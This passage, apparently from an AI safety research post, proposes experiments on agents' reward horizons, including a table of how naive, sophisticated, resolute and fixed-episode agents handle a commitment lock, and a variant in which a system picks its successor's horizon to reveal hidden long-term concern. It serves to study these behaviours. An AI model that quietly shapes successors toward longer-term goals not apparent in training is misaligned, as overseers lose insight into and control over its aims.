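Such an experiment could use the earlier example with a three-step window, in which self 1 can take a reward of 2 immediately or let self 2 choose between 3 at step 3 and 4 at step 4. Suppose self 1 can also give up 0.5 for a lock that forces self 2 to take the 3. The table shows what each kind of agent should do.

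| Agent | Expects to take if it continues without the lock | Buys the lock | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon, naive | 3 | No | 4 |
| Moving horizon, sophisticated | 4 | Yes | 3 |
| Moving horizon, resolute | 3 | No | 3 |
| Merged, with γ above 3/4 | 4 | No | 4 |
| Fixed three-step episodes | 3 | No | 3 |

The resolute and fixed-episode agents behave identically here, but the researcher could tell them apart by giving each the choice at step 2 with no earlier plan. The resolute agent, whose horizon moves, would then take the 4, while the fixed-episode agent would still take the 3 because the 4 arrives after its episode ends.

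The researcher would first have to train a system with a known horizon. The camera task might be a good place to start, because Farquhar and colleagues already varied how many steps ahead their agents optimised. The lock should appear only after training, because training with it could teach the system to buy it or leave it. As in the gym experiment, the researcher should also offer the opposite commitment, here a lock that forces the later self to take the 4.

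A further version could let the system choose its successor's horizon. Redwood Research suspects that long-term goals will often replace short-term ones when a system reflects, partly because a system with short-term goals has less reason to pass them on. If a moving-horizon self gave something up to get a successor with a much longer horizon, it would have some concern for the future that had not been apparent in training.
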